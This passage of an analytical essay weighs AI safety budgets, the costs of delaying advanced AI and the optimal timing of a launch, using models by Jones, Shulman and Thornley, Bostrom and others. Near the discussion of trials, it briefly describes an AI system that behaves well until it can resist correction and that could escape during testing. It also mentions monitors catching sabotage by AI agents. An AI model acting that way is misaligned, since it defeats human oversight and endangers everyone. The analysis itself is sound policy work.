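The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of safety spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, *T* drops out of the condition for zero spending. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget is zero. Far more than a third of the simulations would also give zero. The 1.8% from the simpler rule becomes a one-time total, equivalent to 0.18% of consumption a year for ten years.

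Large budgets can still be worth their full cost if the risk is greater. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With a starting risk of 5% and all other baseline values unchanged, Jones's formula gives an optimal budget of about 8% of GDP a year.

The result of zero spending at a 1% risk also depends on the shape of the curve, which makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the thousandth billion, whereas real funders can start with the best projects. It is easier to ask what a budget of realistic size would have to achieve. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is worth spending if it saves 10,000 American lives on average. With about 340 million Americans, that means lowering the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, from 1% to 0.997%.

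In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion "straightforward to justify". That is about a third of 1% of GDP, which is much easier to defend than 15.8%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. A year of spending at that level would have to lower the risk by about 0.009 percentage points to be worth its cost.

### People not yet born

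Jones's baseline counts only Americans alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, raises the best safety budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs where the best budget is zero falls to 15%. When the full ten years of cost are included, the extra generation matters even more, because it raises the baseline budget from zero to a few percent of GDP.

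Adding one generation is modest compared with giving equal weight to every person who might ever live, which could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to raise taxes and cut things like pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which relies on what living people are willing to pay, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

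Their example is a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The measures therefore lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
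2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit comes after ten years, and discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The discount rate and the value of a life are deliberately unfavourable to the measures. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, though Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 a better estimate.

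AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and most of the rest goes toward reducing pandemic risk, so we can't infer much about AI spending from the total. To pass the same test on its own, the $10 billion would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

That is an AI budget of about $1 billion a year, a hundredth of what Jones finds easy to justify. The figures differ mostly because Shulman and Thornley priced specific kinds of work, while Jones asked how much a society should spend if returns followed a particular curve. Shulman and Thornley also expect returns to fall steeply, partly because each safeguard leaves less risk for the next to remove. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

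They would still let concern for future people affect policy, to the extent that voters share it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for shelters that could help survivors rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

### What a dollar of safety buys

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe. Jones says only that a responsiveness of at least 0.01 "seems plausible". Shulman and Thornley claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand imagined worlds like ours.

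Other plausible assumptions give very different answers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The customers give up services worth about two months of their normal supply, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. This small loss of service to one company's customers removes about a third or more of the risk, while in Jones's baseline a year of American output removes a quarter of it. Gan acknowledges that the figures rest on judgements about risk.

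How much is lost by doing safety research also depends on whether its computing power would otherwise have gone to customers or to capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of better models, whereas taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In Gan's main scenario, customers are the better source if they would get at least 63.5% of the computing power once the most dangerous period of development ends. If they would get less than that, they gain less from a finished system, so less is lost by delaying it, and some of the computing power should come from capability research too.

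A shortage of researchers may also limit how much money can be spent well. Suppose a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including equipment. A budget of $310 billion would then pay for 310,000 of them for a year, and a field can't train that many good researchers in a year or two. Much of the money would go to higher salaries and weaker projects.

Safety budgets can grow faster through spending on computing power than through hiring skilled people. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing use. Computing power can also run AI agents that do some safety research. But extra computing power helps only if somebody knows what to run on it and can check the results, so the supply of skilled people may still limit how much useful safety work gets done.

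### What developers, governments and donors spend

No one publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide for 2024 and calculates that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The $100 million probably leaves out most of what developers spend on the safety of their own models, so the gap is likely much smaller.

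Anthropic released its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026. The figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. If a lab spent $20 billion a year on computing for research, 6% would be $1.2 billion, or twelve times the worldwide estimate for 2024.

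Other companies' figures are harder to find. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want every lab to publish audited figures. Their sample disclosure, whose numbers are only illustrative, has 64% of a lab's computing going to capability research, 4% to other research such as safety, and 4% to filters. Gan cites two higher targets. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, and a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio later called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

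The answer also depends on what counts as safety spending. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, through AI tools, training and technical aid (The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026)). This could protect many people, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into another company. Any part provided as access to OpenAI's products would also cost the company less than the stated price.

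Governments have spent little on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety research grants that the US National Science Foundation announced in 2023. By comparison, federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to using AI to speed up science, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

Donors pay for much of the independent safety work. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Safety would get only part of that, and the money depends on the success of the companies that its recipients are supposed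 to scrutinise. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in AI companies' value would hurt safety funding. One commenter thought it might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less in that world.

Spending on AI infrastructure is far larger than spending on safety. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $376.1 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. These figures include some ordinary data centres because company accounts don't separate AI from other investment. Even so, at the 2026 rate, the four companies spend the whole 2024 estimate for safety in about an hour and twenty minutes. Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

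Comparing safety spending with capability spending doesn't show how much safety spending is right, because spending little would be fine if a serious danger had a cheap fix. But given how much is spent on capabilities, a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the low safety spending. Jones blames the labs' incentives and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax could be positive-sum without being a Pareto improvement, since chip buyers would pay for benefits that mostly go to other people.

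### Choosing between programmes

Even if the country should spend $100 billion more on safety, a particular $100 million programme could be a waste. The case for the larger sum depends on the money funding work that lowers the risk. A programme might pay for research that a developer would have done anyway, improve a score that rises with capability, or encourage a lab to take more risk.

The programme also has to be better than other uses of the money. One reader of the forum post noted that the best health charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, while Jones values an American life at about 2,000 times that amount. The post's author replied that Jones was using the standard that US agencies apply to their own citizens. That is a fair defence of the calculation as advice to the US government, but a donor who cares equally about people everywhere should compare the programme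 with those charities.

Safety programmes can also pass a cost-benefit test too easily. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $100 million programme needs to save only ten Americans on average, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34 million. Researchers could not distinguish an effect that small from zero or from a slight increase in the risk, so advocates can claim that almost any programme is worthwhile, including one that does nothing.

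Funders can choose better by comparing programmes on results they can observe. Suppose two teams each ask for $10 million to improve the monitoring of AI agents. In a test that neither team has seen, the first team's monitor catches 90% of attempted sabotage and the second team's catches 60%, with the same number of false alarms. A funder then has a good reason to prefer the first team, even though the test can't show how many lives either monitor would save.

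## What delay costs, and when faster progress is safer

If advanced AI could prevent many deaths, a safety rule that delays it could cost lives, as slow drug reviews seem to have done.

### A year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would halve this rate, delaying it by a year would lead to about 31 million more deaths, equal to just under 0.4% of the people alive today. If the AI might also kill everyone, a year's delay would reduce expected deaths only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

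A month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.03 percentage points. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay lowers it by about 2 points, but that scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Counting lives gives every death the same weight, but people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. If those who died during the delay would otherwise have lived 15 more years on average, and the average person has 40 years left, the bar for a year's delay falls to about 0.14 points. But if AI could keep people healthy for centuries, the old would lose nearly as many years as the young by dying before it arrived, and the bar would return to about 0.4 points.

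If we count economic gains, a delay has to reduce the risk of universal death by more to be worthwhile, because people have to wait for those gains too. Counting future people lowers the required reduction, because universal death would prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay only postpones some of the benefits. Giving one future generation of the same size equal weight would halve the required reduction to about 0.2 percentage points.

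### How much risk the benefits would justify

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. The model compares two futures. In one, people never adopt advanced AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year. In the other, they adopt it immediately and face a single chance of extinction, δ. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year. Adoption is worthwhile if

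(1 − δ) × value of life with AI > value of life without AI

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − (value of life without AI / value of life with AI)

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich they already are. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and satisfaction has a ceiling.

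Jones assumes that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. With γ = 2, satisfaction is then 7 − 1/c, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Even infinite consumption would raise satisfaction only from 6 to 7. Adding up all future years gives

value = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the death rate plus 1% for discounting, net of births.

| Future | r | g | Value | Highest acceptable risk |
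|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 2% | 350 − 25 = 325 | – |
| AI speeds up growth | 2% | 10% | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI also halves death rates | 1.5% | 10% | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458 | 29% |

Faster growth adds little because people are already near the ceiling and would get closer to it without AI. Halving death rates adds far more because it gives people more years to enjoy what they have. It also offsets the danger directly because, as Jones notes, a person who avoids one cause of death, such as cancer, can still die of another, such as AI.

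The same comparison gives these limits for other values of γ:

| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A simpler version of the model gives a similar result when satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. It assumes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. In this model, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because a 2% chance of losing a life worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, more than the 10% they would gain.

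Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they would accept more risk than richer people with the same preferences. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and adopting their view would lower all the limits.

### A high limit is not a reason to hurry

Jones's limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Suppose γ is 2, AI would halve death rates, and the risk is 10%, well below the limit of 29%. By Jones's formulas, waiting a year would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to about 9.5%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for pauses, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in more cases.

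Whether AI reduces death rates matters even more to people who give the future a lot of weight. When Jones discounts the future less, with γ = 2 and an immediate jump to infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce death rates. But it rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them, because lower death rates mean longer lives and a larger population in every later year. This is a strong argument against giving up AI forever, but a short delay would lose very little of the benefit, since later generations would still live longer.

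Waiting is especially valuable when people can learn about a danger before it does lasting harm. Jones reports that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) showed it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible.

For example, suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 300. Adopting it everywhere immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Now suppose a one-year trial in a tenth of the economy would reveal whether it is dangerous, with a loss of only 30 if it is. If it is safe, the trial year brings a benefit of 1 and the remaining nine years bring 90. Starting with the trial has an expected value of 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8, so it is much better than adopting the technology everywhere at once.

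If people could undo nine-tenths of the harm, immediate adoption would be worth 74 and the trial 72.2, so there would be no reason to start slowly, even though the technology would be just as likely to be dangerous.

A trial helps only if it can reveal a danger without causing the full harm. A faulty AI medical assistant on trial in one hospital might harm a few patients before doctors notice. But an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction would pass the trial, and one that escaped during the trial could do as much harm as one that everyone had adopted.

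### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Delay can be dangerous if existing technology already puts the world at risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe.

Their simplest model has only state risk, which builds up over time. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe until it develops technologies that make it safe. If this takes 50 years, the chance of survival is about 61%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the wait to 25 years and raises the chance to 78%. If technology stops advancing during the dangerous period, the risk continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain. It is also certain if technology keeps advancing but never brings safety, in which case speed makes no difference in the long run.

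Growing wealth is one reason to hope that societies will become safer. As people get richer, giving up a dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they demand more safety. The hazard rate may therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising as dangerous technologies arrive and then falling as people spend more on protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which richer societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

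In this model, wealth is enough to make long-term survival possible only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, extra consumption stays so attractive that even the best policy doesn't reduce the hazard fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives a long-term survival chance of about 65%. Skipping ahead by ten years of ordinary growth raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people avoid ten years of exposure to the hazard. A one-off risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel this modest gain.

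Each advance also carries its own risk, called step risk. If an advance is equally dangerous however soon it follows the last one, speed doesn't affect total step risk. If hurried advances are more dangerous, perhaps because engineers have less time to test them, going faster increases step risk while reducing state risk.

For example, suppose that at normal speed a dangerous period adds 0.20 to the total hazard through state risk and 0.05 through step risk. Doubling the speed halves the first and doubles the second:

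| Speed of progress | State risk | Step risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |

Double speed is safest here, but half speed would be safest if the two starting figures were swapped. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), it is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

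This argument works against stopping permanently, but it is much weaker against a short pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause adds about 0.1 percentage points of state risk. The pause lowers total risk if researchers use the time to reduce the risk of the next step by more than that.

The argument also assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain. AI could create this problem if it helped people design viruses sooner than it helped them make vaccines. Speeding up protection alone would avoid the problem. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, one commenter suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing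 growth, and doubts that faster growth helps if the peak in risk is very high.

Finally, people have to turn their demand for safety into policy. One objection, raised in a discussion of the earlier draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that safety measures may never come if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. Both objections seem strong for AI, because developers racing for a prize don't choose the level of safety that the public would.

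Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say that the result isn't an argument against regulation, since growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if AI permanently lowered their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise their life expectancy if

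(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

Like Jones's limits, these compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays when people don't discount the future:

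| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress often favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also allows an early launch because the risk soon becomes small. The longest delays occur when safety progress is between these two extremes.

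If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year. Four-fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, would have survived an immediate launch. The reduction in risk and these deaths nearly cancel out, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

The 2.5% death rate is a weak point. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year, but the actual death rate is about 0.75%. With a 0.75% rate, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years. This is probably too long, because people alive today would die at higher rates as they aged. But a more realistic model would probably still give a best delay of several years in this case.

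Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy tends to be developing the system quickly and then pausing before wide use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors, so a month of delay once the system exists reduces the risk more than a month of delay years earlier. In many cases the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

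Ideally, the length of the pause would depend on test results, but passing one test may be only weak evidence that a system is safe. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could start too early and make people less willing to pause later, or push development into secret military projects. Developers could also accumulate computing power and better algorithms during a pause, then make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

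In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations and most of what living people care about. Haggstrom argues that few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

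In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, another critic expected people to cite the paper as a general case for acceleration, despite its narrow assumptions. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible position, but he did not endorse it as the whole answer. That is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but it also means that a government can't determine from the 97% figure how much risk to accept.

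### Facts, and whose welfare counts

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the starting risk is 99% and safety work reduces it by 0.1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to wait 58 years. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk at all, the best choice is never to launch. So someone could share the paper's focus on living people and still support a ban.

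People who care most about humanity's long-term survival can also disagree about speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster progress appeals to those who think most of the danger comes from staying too long at a risky stage of technology. Those who think it comes from rushing development, or who expect governments not to respond to the danger, should want to slow down.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of universal death by 0.25 percentage points and postpones a halving of death rates. If we count present lives, the delay isn't worthwhile, because it would need to lower the chance by about 0.4 points. It is worthwhile if we count ordinary years of life, which requires a reduction of only 0.14 points, or if we count one future generation equally, which requires about 0.2.

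Living people would also disagree about delay. Suppose AI would halve a person's chance of dying that year. By waiting, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying would lose 3 percentage points of survival and gain only 0.25. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance would lose 0.035 points and gain the same 0.25. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off tends to shorten the best delay.

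*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Leaders who would personally benefit from an early launch may therefore take more risk than is good for everyone, even if they judge the danger correctly.

The choice of γ is partly factual, because economists can study how people trade money against risk. But deciding whose preferences to use for a gamble that affects everyone is a value judgement. Haggstrom's demand for consent raises a further issue, since a launch could benefit most people and still be wrong if nobody had asked them.

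These differences in values matter less when waiting has a large effect. If a year's delay lowered the chance of universal death by 5 percentage points, even the 80-year-old would be more likely to survive by waiting. If the delay didn't lower the chance at all, both the old and the young would lose by waiting.
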